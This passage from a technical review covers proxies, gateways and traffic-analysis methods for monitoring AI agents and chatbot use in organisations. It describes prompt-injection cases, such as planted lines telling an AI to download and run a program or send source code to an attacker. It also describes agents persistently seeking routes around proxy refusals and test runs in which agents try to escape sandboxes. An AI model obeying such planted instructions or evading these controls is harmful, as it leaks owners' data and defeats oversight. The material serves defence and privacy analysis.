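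Some software on managed devices also refuses the substitute certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that browsers skipped certificate pinning, a stricter check, when an administrator had installed the root certificate. The ChatGPT desktop and mobile applications do not skip it. OpenAI lets companies add their own certificates to the list these applications accept, but the companies have to distribute the change to each managed device. Otherwise, a company can keep personal accounts out by blocking the applications' addresses, which also locks out its own ChatGPT accounts. Custom-built agents may also fail, because many Python and Node.js programs use their own list of root certificates instead of the operating system's and can't connect until someone adds the company's certificate. Administrators may be tempted to exempt the provider from inspection, but the exemption then covers everyone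 who uses it.

Some other traffic is hard to inspect with a proxy. Many products cannot decrypt QUIC, a newer transport that browsers use for much of the web, so administrators commonly block it, and browsers fall back to ordinary TLS. Developers often upload code over SSH, which has its own encryption and doesn't use certificate authorities in the same way as TLS. Live voice sessions leave little time for checking, and PayPal's gateway forwards the audio as it arrives instead of collecting it first.

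Finally, an application can encrypt content a second time, so that removing TLS reveals only more encrypted data. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the device encrypts each AI request for particular servers whose software it has verified, and nobody in between can read it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a related design for services that resell access to models. The client sends its request only after verifying that the TLS connection ends inside a protected area of the server's hardware that even the server's operator cannot access. This protects users from a dishonest reseller, but it would also prevent an employer's proxy from inspecting the traffic. An employer can still see the destination and block it.

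### The security cost

Durumeric and colleagues examined nearly eight billion connections and found that products had intercepted 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a set of shopping sites and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare. Interception usually weakened the connections. Of those that passed through a network appliance, 62% became less secure and 58% had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker read them later. The researchers also tested twelve corporate appliances and found that, with default settings, eleven exposed connections to known attacks and five introduced severe flaws such as failing to check certificates properly.

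In the same year, *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advised organisations that need inspection to verify that their products check certificates correctly. In *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) tested thirteen appliances, some both before and after alerting the vendors, and found several security problems.

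The latest test results are more mixed. *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024) reports 2022 tests of two proxies, Squid and Mitmproxy, and two antivirus products against 49 kinds of faulty or unusual certificates. Both proxies rejected certificates from an unknown authority and certificates for the wrong website. However, three of the four products accepted revoked certificates, which an authority has withdrawn, for example because someone stole the key. The sample is small and includes no commercial appliance, so it can't show whether the products companies buy today are better than those of 2017. Buyers should ask for test results on the current version.

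An inspecting proxy concentrates risk even if it checks certificates well, because it handles the whole company's prompts, source code and credentials in readable form. Anyone who steals the private key behind its root certificate can impersonate any website to every device that trusts the certificate. Berbecaru and colleagues note that such root certificates may be valid for around ten years and stay on the device after the product stops working, so removing the proxy has to include removing the certificate. An attacker who controls the proxy can read and change the model's answers, so an agent may run a command that the model never gave. A state that makes its citizens install a root certificate gains the same powers over their connections.

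### Reading what employees write

The law in many countries treats reading a message differently from recording where it went. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his messages on a work chat account. The court told national judges to consider whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, whether it had a legitimate reason and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. It also said that reading content needs a stronger justification than monitoring the flow of messages. An employer in Europe can therefore defend a log of visited AI services more easily than a record of prompts. Under EU data-protection law, an employee's consent rarely counts as freely given, so the employer usually needs another legal basis. In Germany, the works council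 has a right to take part in the decision before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

American employers have more freedom. Federal wiretapping law permits interception if one party consents, and companies usually get that consent through the computer-use policy that staff accept. Some states require more. New York has required employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring since 2022.

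The case for inspection is that a company can't enforce a rule about confidential data without seeing the data. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. They also cite IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered breaches. One in five reported a breach due to unapproved AI, and high levels of unapproved AI use added an average of $670,000 to the cost of a breach. With inspection, an employer can let staff use an approved service instead of banning AI tools, while the proxy blocks personal accounts and recognisable secrets.

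The privacy objection is stronger for chatbots than for most websites. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes with their manager, sometimes in the middle of a work task, and a proxy that logs full prompts records all of it under their names. Canale and Soulis designed their detector never to read prompts, and they are uneasy even about inferring a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic. Staff who know the company reads everything may also switch to their own phones, where the company cannot see their traffic.

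Much of this conflict comes from what the company keeps after decryption. Account restriction has the firmest technical basis of the policies in this section, and it needs no record of what anyone wrote because the proxy only adds a line to each request. Automatic filtering can also discard the text after making a decision. An employer could inspect only traffic to the addresses of AI services, tell staff about it and keep text only when a filter finds a likely secret. PayPal's gateway partly follows this approach. It records each person's use and cost, and the component that computes its traffic statistics works on a copy of the prompts and answers without storing them.

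## Routing an organisation's own agents through a gateway

Many of the difficulties described so far arise because people bring their own accounts and devices to work. An organisation avoids most of these difficulties when it runs an agent itself. The organisation chooses the machine, can install the proxy's root certificate before the agent starts, and can block every route to the internet except the one through its gateway. The proxy also handles less private information, because the traffic comes from assigned tasks rather than personal conversations.

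### One way out

The starting principle is that access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion", as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975, so that a program can reach nothing until someone grants it access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that coding agents routinely do the opposite. Once installed, they have the user's files, credentials and network access.

An organisation can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents whose sandbox has no direct connection to the outside, only a local channel to a proxy. Any program the agent starts has the same limits, including scripts the agent writes.

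This isolation can be missing without anyone noticing, so a sandbox's label is poor evidence of it. In a check of *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for training agents, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a modified version of the software that creates them installed the guard that blocks it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested every restriction before each agent started and discarded any sandbox where a restriction failed.

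The proxy at the end of the channel compares each request with an ordered list of rules. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, the rules match the host, the path and the HTTP method, which distinguishes reading from writing. Matching the path and method of encrypted requests requires TLS inspection. Ready-made rules for common package registries follow, and a final rule denies everything else. The proxy refuses a forbidden request immediately and gives the reason, so the agent's tools don't hang. In a log-only mode, it records what a policy would block without blocking anything. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes adding the developers' own certificate authority to the separate trust lists that some programming languages use, so that programs in those languages accept the proxy.

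Each agent gets its own allowlist. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which research and development agents can reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while operations agents can reach Anthropic and the messaging services Slack and Telegram. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a stricter design for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers. An agent can reach only DNS, the gateway and, typically, one model address, and the sandboxes that run its code usually reach nothing. If a task needs the internet, its traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person must approve it.

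The healthcare deployment also keeps credentials out of the sandbox. An audit had found 12 API keys in a shell configuration file. Now a small proxy beside each agent holds the keys. The agent's container never holds them, so the agent can't leak them, but it can still misuse them, because the proxy will use them for any request that the rules allow. Tallam relates this to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone gets a program with more authority than they have to act on their behalf.

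The gateway also logs every request with the identity of the agent that made it. In the Beam system, the connection from each sandbox carries the sandbox's identity to a shared service, so each log entry belongs to one sandbox. This identifies the agent but not necessarily the person it is acting for. Tallam explains that a person may delegate to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls a tool, and that existing systems typically keep only the most recent caller. A useful log would record the whole chain of delegation. An organisation can record this chain at launch for agents it starts itself, but would have to reconstruct it for an agent that an employee installed.

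### Why the check sits outside the agent

An agent can't reliably tell which parts of the text it reads are instructions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular Python project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling any AI to download and run a program, and the assistant may comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A standing instruction to ignore such lines may not work, because the model processes it as text too.

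*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts, extra training and other defences that rely on the agent's own judgement fail when somebody manipulates that judgement, because they leave the agent to enforce the rules that constrain it. The paper concludes that checks on an agent have to run independently of it and, for high-stakes actions, follow fixed rules.

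The paper bases its design on Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller sets the policy and simple switches enforce it. Ethane works only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point. For agents, the paper proposes a proxy beside each one that allows, edits or denies every outgoing request, or asks the user. The policy comes from a control system that the agent cannot reach. Fixed rules can keep an agent away from unapproved addresses but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one, so a second component would check whether each disclosure fits its context. The paper gives a reference design but does not test it.

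The proposal seems to conflict with the end-to-end argument, a classic principle of network design that Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in 1984 and that people often shorten to "keep the network dumb". As Tran and colleagues explain it, a function belongs at the ends of a connection when only the ends can carry it out correctly and completely. They answer that the end here is the agent, and an agent that can be manipulated cannot reliably block its own leaks.

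This answer is only partly convincing, because the model and the machine it acts on are at the same end of the connection. An operating-system sandbox on a laptop is also beyond the model's control, and it can stop file deletions and local commands that never produce any traffic. Pirch and colleagues place the check on the device, treating the model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the operating system's kernel. The argument shows that the check must be outside the model's reach, but not whether it should run on the device or in the network.

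Tran and colleagues also write that central control "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere". That is true of controlling which addresses an agent can contact, provided the sandbox leaves no other route, but not of deciding whether particular data should go to an address. They concede that an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies and so lead the second component to approve a disclosure it should have stopped.

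### One policy at four interception points

A check that can run in several places should give the same answer in each. Shaw tested this in November 2026 on a system with four interception points: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's code, a gateway in front of a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a web proxy, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four send a description of the proposed action to the same decision service, which returns allow or deny.

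Of the 1,546 test cases, 186 came from the system's own test suite, and Shaw generated the other 1,360 with awkward inputs, such as very large numbers and unusual spellings of addresses. Six cases could run only inside the policy engines, so Shaw used the remaining 1,540 to compare the other three points with the wrapper in the agent's code.

| Interception point | Cases compared with the agent-code check | Different decisions | Cases it could not carry | Cases with no decision | Median time per decision |
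|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Baseline | – | 0 | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| Tool gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 | 91.8 ms |
| Web proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 | 43.9 ms |

The decisions never differed in 1,865 comparisons, and two repeat runs gave the same result. Since all four points query the same service, this mainly shows that each one describes an action accurately when it can describe it. The five cases without a decision occurred because an error in handling very large numbers kept the hook from querying the service. The hook refused the call without recording a decision in the strict setting, and didn't stop the call in the default setting.

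The cases that an enforcement point could not represent are a bigger concern for anyone writing a policy. A web request has no field for the chain of people and agents behind it, so the proxy can't apply a rule about delegation. Most of the gaps at the tool gateway and the hook came from the test set-up, so a different one might close them. A missing field can disable a rule without any error. When a tool call reached the service without a destination, the service treated a destination allowlist as not applicable and allowed the call. An operator who relies on such a list should check that it can take effect at each enforcement point in use.

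Shaw also deliberately broke the interception points. When a faulty one dropped a call's arguments, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only comparing the recorded request with the original revealed the fault. A log should therefore record the request the decision service received as well as the decision it returned.

### Which agents come with network limits

Organisations that buy an agent often have to switch network filtering on or build it themselves. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agents as they stood at the end of August 2026. Two researchers and three language models rated whether each agent could deny outbound traffic by default or restrict it to a list of domains. The count below uses the majority of the five ratings.

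| Network filtering | Agents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | 4 | Codex CLI, Cursor, Zed, Open Interpreter |
| Available, but off by default | 11 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf |
| Absent | 16 | Cline, OpenCode, Aider |
| Unclear | 9 | Devin, Google Jules |

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a July study of the source code of eleven coding agents, likewise found that the most sandboxing work had gone into OpenAI's Codex and that Claude Code's sandbox was optional. In May, Pirch and colleagues compared four general-purpose assistants. NemoClaw, which wraps another agent in a sandbox, filtered network traffic fully, and IronClaw filtered it partly. Nanobot and OpenClaw, by far the best known of the four, did not filter it.

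Vendors have a reason to leave network isolation off. Zhu and colleagues ran six coding agents on two tasks that contained hidden attacks, ten times with isolation and ten times without. Isolation cut the share of attack steps that succeeded from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also cut the share of task requirements the agents met from 90.9% to 66.4%. Nearly all of that second drop came from steps that needed the network. In one task, installing a package also triggered a hidden upload to the attacker, and blocking the package registry stopped both the installation and the upload.

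A gateway with an allowlist is less drastic. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and coding agent on 89 tasks behind a proxy that permitted 205 domains, including the common registries. They also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The network list probably caused only a small part of the drop in success. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights alone, and to 65.1% under the full policy. Only one task became impossible because of the network limits alone.

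Agents rarely gave up when the proxy refused their requests. A run that hit the network limit recorded 10.5 refusals on average, and many runs ran out of time while the agent looked for another way to finish. An organisation that introduces a gateway should therefore budget for longer and more expensive runs.

### What a permitted destination lets through

An allowlist controls which destinations an agent can reach, but not what it can download from them or send to them. *Avalon-M1* describes an allowlist that permitted a public registry for the Go programming language. The registry also served later versions of the code that the agent was supposed to fix, which in effect contained the answer. The developers had to put rules blocking the project and all its copies ahead of the rule allowing the registry. The Beam system can instead send registry requests to an internal mirror or a chosen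 snapshot, so the organisation decides what the agent can download.

Outbound data raises the same problem. A code host stores the company's repositories and those of strangers under one domain name, so a rule that allows the domain also allows uploads to strangers' repositories. Rules on paths and accounts reduce this risk. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway cannot monitor what the recipient does with the data once it has left.

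The proxy also cannot determine why the agent is sending something. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical details, which are appropriate in a health application but violate privacy when sent to a restaurant-booking service. A rule can separate these cases by destination unless one permitted service handles both. In that case, the proxy has to rely on labels attached to the data earlier or on the agent's own description of its task.

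### A policy for one coding agent

For example, a company might permit only Anthropic's models and run an agent that upgrades a package, reads the release notes, tests the code and uploads the result. The company's gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and applies the first rule that matches.

| Order | Destination | Decision | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's API | Allow model calls from the company's account | Company key, which the proxy adds |
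| 2 | Internal mirror of the package registry | Allow downloads | None |
| 3 | This project's repository at the code host | Allow downloads and uploads | Token for this repository only, which the proxy adds |
| 4 | Everything else at the code host | Deny | – |
| 5 | Listed documentation sites | Allow reading | None |
| 6 | Everything else | Deny, give the reason, and let the agent ask for a person's approval | – |

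For each request, the gateway logs the developer who started the task, the agent, the sandbox, the rule and the decision. The six model calls match rule 1, the new package version comes from the mirror, and the upload matches rule 3. The tests run inside the sandbox and need no network. If the release notes are on an unlisted site, the developer gets a request for approval.

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the release notes, and the model follows them. If the instructions tell the agent to send the source code to an unknown server, rule 6 stops the request, and the log links the attempt to this task. If they name another repository at the same code host, rule 4 stops the request, but a filter that saw only domain names could not. An instruction to reveal the API key fails because the key isn't in the sandbox.

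The gateway won't stop an agent that follows an instruction to add a security flaw to the project, because the agent uploads the altered code to the right repository with the right token, as it would in an ordinary upload. The company has to set a rule at the code host that requires human review before code is merged. Reading from documentation sites leaves a smaller gap, since every request sends the site some text, so rule 5 should list only sites that the company trusts.

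The company can start in log-only mode and see which refusals would have interrupted real work. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, five tasks accounted for half of all blocked actions, most of which were network refusals. A few additions to the list may therefore prevent many of the interruptions.

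## Recognising agents without decrypting their traffic

A gateway suits agents that an organisation runs itself. An internet provider, or an employer whose staff use their own phones, cannot decrypt the traffic or choose where an agent runs. They can compare destinations with a list, but a relay or VPN hides the true destination. The remaining evidence is the message that opens the connection and the size, direction and timing of the packets that follow.

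### What a TLS client fingerprint records

JA3, which Salesforce engineers published in 2017, computes a short code from the client's opening TLS message. It lists the numbers for the TLS version, encryption methods, extensions and two elliptic curve fields in the order the client sent them, then hashes the list into 32 characters. Identical lists always give the same code, so an analyst can look it up in a table of known software. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) gives the example of a single JA3 value that linked many samples of the Dyre malware, and the link holds even if the malware's addresses, domain names and certificates change.

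JA3 became much less useful when Chrome began shuffling the order of its extensions, because one browser now produces a new fingerprint at almost every connection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the newer JA4 sorts the extensions first, so their order no longer matters. Part of a JA4 fingerprint is also readable. One that begins "t13d1516h2" belongs to a client that uses TCP and TLS 1.3, gives a server name, offers 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions, and prefers HTTP/2. Two short hashes follow, one of the encryption methods and one of the extensions and signature algorithms, so an analyst can see where two similar clients differ. Encrypted Client Hello doesn't remove the fingerprint, because the outer opening message still contains an unencrypted list of options.

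Programs that use the same TLS library with the same settings have the same TLS fingerprint. An analyst's home-made agent and a script that downloads weather data will match if they use the same version of Python and the same web library. An agent that controls an ordinary copy of Chrome has the same fingerprint as everyone else using that version. Kang and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Anderson and others that found different applications sharing a fingerprint.

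One program can also have several fingerprints. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found 21 different JA4 values among the web-agent tools it tested, and some tools produced more than one, depending on the transport protocol and the state of the TLS session. If a program presents another program's list of options, the observer records the wrong software.

TLS fingerprints help most when the observer already knows the destination. If a company has approved one coding agent and knows its fingerprint, a connection to the agent's provider from a different TLS library is a reason to ask the developer about it. The same fingerprint on a connection to an unknown server is almost no evidence of an agent. Websites can do more with fingerprints because they can compare a fingerprint with the browser name in the request.

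### Why encrypted answers leak

Once the connection is open, encryption hides the content of each message but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for the ciphers that TLS commonly uses:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

This matters more for language models than for most web pages because models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. If each token travels in its own message, an observer can subtract the constant overhead to learn the token's length. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that begins "Sure, there is a", which produces the lengths 6, 6, 3 and 2 if each word includes the space after it.

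Many phrases fit those four numbers, but far fewer sensible paragraphs fit a sequence of a hundred. Weiss and colleagues exploited this in 2024 by training a language model to write text that matched the observed lengths. In the results Canale and Soulis cite, the method reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

The pauses between messages can also reveal something about the content, because some services use speculative decoding, which produces predictable text faster than difficult text. The total time a response takes gives a rough count of its tokens. McDonald and Bar Or mention earlier work that used this count to infer the target language of a translation.

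Agents add a further pattern because they alternate between calling a model and running tools. Zhang and colleagues show that a web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary, whereas image generation produces a short text, a long pause and a large transfer. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents and found bursts near the start of each step. When Claude Code searches the web, the model's provider runs the search, so the traffic on the network is mainly between the agent and the model. When Claude Code fetches a particular page, it looks up the site's name and downloads the page directly.

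In the package upgrade, an observer could therefore expect a large upload after the agent read the source files, then a download of the release notes from another address. Later uploads would grow with the conversation.

### Telling assistants, models and tasks apart

Zhang and colleagues call their method AgentPrint. The 50 agents in their study were custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions, files and tools. They chose popular ones that used at least one tool or outside service, wrote 150 prompts for each to make it use its special functions, and submitted the prompts through an automated browser. They divided each traffic recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

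In the best of four settings, the network identified the GPT with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over the 50 GPTs. The score fell to 0.812 when the network was given only the main connection's traffic and some recordings came from GPTs outside the 50.

This task is narrower than finding agents on a network. The observer already knows that the user is on ChatGPT, and the test assumes the user runs one GPT at a time with no other browsing mixed in. The researchers discarded text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters, which would have been hard to tell apart. The 50 GPTs contributed 7,311 recordings and GPTs outside that set contributed only 428, although users had created more than 755,000 GPTs by October 2024.

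The researchers then inferred users' occupations from the GPTs they used. They simulated 3,306 users in occupations that language models can assist, and the true occupational group was among the method's first three guesses for 73.9% of them. Across all 923 occupations in a US government database, this fell to 58.9%. For 49 real people it was 69.1%, but the researchers captured no traffic from them. Instead, the participants ranked the GPTs they would use at work, and the researchers added errors at the network's error rate.

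The result for real people is also weaker than it looks. Managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49, so always naming these three groups would have been right for 67%. But the method's first guess was right for 46%, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager".

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether traffic reveals which model is answering. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models in 100 separate sessions, for 60,000 interactions in total. Using 168 measurements of each traffic recording, such as the size and spacing of bursts, a classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the ten models, so guessing would give 10%.

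The classifier could separate two models built on the same base model, so it recognises a particular installation and not just a type of model. This helps explain why accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, and to between 75.0% and 88.8% when they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

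The same study also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task. In some teams all messages went through a central planner, and in others every agent could talk to every other. A classifier given only the encrypted traffic between agents and model identified the kind of task in about 83% of cases when trained on teams with the same structure and 52% when trained on the other, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one member of the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78.0%, depending on the structure.

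Several features of the design favour the classifier. The researchers ran all the models on their own server, so the timing did not vary with other customers' demand as it can on a commercial service. They recorded the agent teams on an internal connection of the same machine. The classifier could choose only among the ten models, so it would have identified an eleventh as one of them. The paper's numbers are also sometimes inconsistent. The abstract gives 2,838 multi-agent runs, but the method section gives 3,970 retained runs, and some headline accuracies are higher than those in the main results.

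Li and colleagues come closest to an employer's situation, because they recorded Claude Code, Codex CLI and Qwen Code working with models from several companies. They collected 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, grouped into five scenarios such as programming, answering general questions and cybersecurity misuse. The best of 13 existing classifiers recognised the scenario in 72.7% of test runs, and the worst in 43.1%. Accuracy was lower for individual steps, such as a search or a file download, ranging from 35.5% to 46.2%.

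| Study | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the main results | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 custom GPTs | – | 86.7% | 2% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 10 models | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 6 kinds of prompt | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 10 kinds of multi-agent task | 90.7% | 86.0% | 10% |
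| Li and colleagues | 5 scenarios for coding agents | – | 72.7% | 20% |

Li and colleagues also tested whether traffic reveals misuse. All 13 classifiers had an accuracy above 90%, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so calling every run harmless would also have scored 90.4%. Seven classifiers missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four of those seven detected nearly all the attacks on a website, which involve scanning and repeated requests, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Those runs look like ordinary programming because the text that would distinguish them is encrypted. The best classifier made only four mistakes in 209 runs, but it had trained on other runs of the same 20 tasks, and a real attacker could give an agent a different task.

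### One sensitive topic among many questions

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft studied the harder and more realistic problem of finding rare conversations about one topic. They asked each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. For comparison, they also asked each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted messages in the answers.

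They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision at every level of recall. A perfect score is 100%. The score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest scores, between 71% and 78%, were for two Amazon models and one small Microsoft model.

They then projected the results onto traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the observer would find one in five of the conversations about money laundering and flag no others.

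This projection depends on the classifier making no false positives in the test. Precision is 100% at any base rate if the false-positive rate is exactly zero, but a test without false positives doesn't prove that it is. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when f is greater than about 3/n. Such a test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n.

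The paper doesn't give n, the number of unrelated conversations tested, but its figures suggest about 2,340. For four models, the projected precision falls to 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which is what one false positive in about 2,340 unrelated conversations would give. That is also a fifth of 11,716, and a fifth is a usual share to set aside for testing. With n at about 2,340, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.13%. Every 10,000 unrelated conversations could then produce 13 false alarms for every 0.2 correct flags, a precision of about 1.5%.

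The test is therefore compatible with any precision from about 1.5% to 100%. To show a precision of at least 90% at this recall and base rate, the researchers would have needed about 1.35 million unrelated conversations with no false positives. McDonald and Bar Or call for a conservative interpretation but add that the consistency across models suggests a real risk. However, every model received the same background questions, so a question that is easy to rule out for one model may be easy for the others.

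There are also reasons to expect an observer to do better. In a test on about 121,000 recorded conversations with one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. An observer who watches one person for months can also combine evidence from many conversations. But the background questions covered many subjects, so the experiment can't show how often the classifier would confuse a question about money laundering with one about a similar legal topic, such as tax evasion.

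### Precision when agents are rare

All four studies start with AI traffic already separated from other traffic. None measures how often a classifier mistakes a video call, a software update or an ordinary script for an agent, the error that matters most to someone monitoring a whole network.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a detector examines flows (the packets of one connection) with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that one flow in 1,000 comes from an agent. Out of a million flows, 1,000 come from agents, and the detector catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only 100 flows, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000.

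The table gives the precision for other values, always with a recall of 90%.

| Share of flows that come from agents | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

A claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would need, at minimum, an error-free test on about 30,000 flows without agents. Several of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested marked none of the 189 harmless runs as malicious, but by the same calculation their true error rate on harmless runs could be as high as 1.6%.

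An observer can improve precision by checking destinations first. If a firewall passes only connections to known AI services to the classifier, agents make up a much larger share of the traffic it examines, and an employer might use it to separate coding agents from chatbots. In that case, however, the address already provides most of the identifying information. Traffic analysis would add most where the address does not identify the service, as with an unlisted relay or a VPN. There the classifier has to examine a large amount of other traffic. A VPN also mixes several activities in one tunnel, so the observer no longer has the clean recording of a single interaction that the studies rely on.

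Repeated flags for the same device are better evidence than one flag, since an agent run usually opens many connections. The 3,114 runs that Li and colleagues recorded produced 276,417 flows, or about 89 each. But false positives repeat as well. At a false positive rate of 1%, a laptop that runs no agent and opens 5,000 connections a day would collect about 50 false flags a day, and a nightly backup that looks like an agent will be flagged every night. An employer can check by asking the laptop's owner, but an internet provider with millions of customers can't.

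### What padding and batching remove

AI companies can make their traffic harder to read by adding text of random length to each message (padding), sending several tokens together (batching), or mixing in dummy messages (injection). After Weiss and colleagues published their attack, Cloudflare added padding to its AI products. From June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers whose models they had tested. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or had not replied by November 2025.

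McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of each defence on GPT-4o mini because it was vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models.

| Defence | Area under the precision-recall curve, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, on Microsoft's live service | 97.5% to 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Batching five tokens, simulated | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
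| Injection, simulated | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These reductions of a few points make a large difference when target conversations are rare. In the test, target conversations were nearly as common as unrelated ones. In the main experiment, a model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% at a recall of 10%, compared with 100% for the models that scored above 97%. This supports McDonald and Bar Or's judgement that padding probably reduces the attack below a practical risk for now.

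Batching varies more from one model to another. Two older Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and its lighter version, sent about 55 tokens at a time, and projected precision for them never exceeded 0.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 at a time, but projected precision for it was still 100% at 5% recall. McDonald and Bar Or think these companies probably batch tokens to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not to protect privacy.

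Batching and padding messages doesn't hide the pattern of an agent's activity over time. Zhang and colleagues note that large services already do both. AgentPrint relies on packet counts and volumes over time, including the pauses while tools run, so it doesn't need the length of each token. Pouryousef and colleagues removed every measurement of size and volume from their multi-agent data, and a classifier still recognised the task in 54.0% or 58.7% of cases, depending on the team's structure. They conclude that a defence has to change the whole traffic profile, including timing and bursts.

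The 2026 studies can't show how well the providers' fixes work. Pouryousef and colleagues streamed each piece of text separately from their own server, without a commercial provider's defences. Li and colleagues recorded traffic from commercial models in 2026, after OpenAI's fix, but didn't compare padded with unpadded traffic. The strongest protection would be to send messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate, but this uses a lot of bandwidth and delays the answer, which streaming is meant to deliver sooner.

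Stronger padding would also make it harder for an employer to recognise agents in encrypted traffic, unless the employer has a proxy that can decrypt the messages.

### What the same method reveals about people

A classifier that can recognise a kind of agent task can also recognise a kind of question, without the observer having access to the user's device. For that reason, researchers mostly present this work as a warning. McDonald and Bar Or consider an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi trying to find out who is discussing political dissent or a health problem. Li and colleagues propose that companies use traffic analysis to audit agents without reading private content, but acknowledge that attackers could use it to infer what users are doing.

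The choice of assistant can be sensitive by itself. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rate 12,432 popular custom GPTs by what their use would reveal about a person. The model classified 3,184 as directly revealing an occupation, 159 a religious belief, 110 a health condition and 25 a political orientation. These ratings are not based on observations of users. An observer interested in one group would need to recognise only a few GPTs.

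Traffic analysis also blurs the European Court of Human Rights' distinction between reading messages and monitoring their flow, because it uses only the flow to infer something about the content. An employer that adopted it to avoid the rules on reading messages would still learn, with some probability, what staff ask about, and staff would find the analysis harder to notice than a proxy's certificate.

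Errors are also harder to correct with traffic analysis. If a proxy wrongly flags a prompt, the employee and the employer can read the text together. Traffic analysis produces only a score, so the employee would have to disclose the conversation to prove the classifier wrong.

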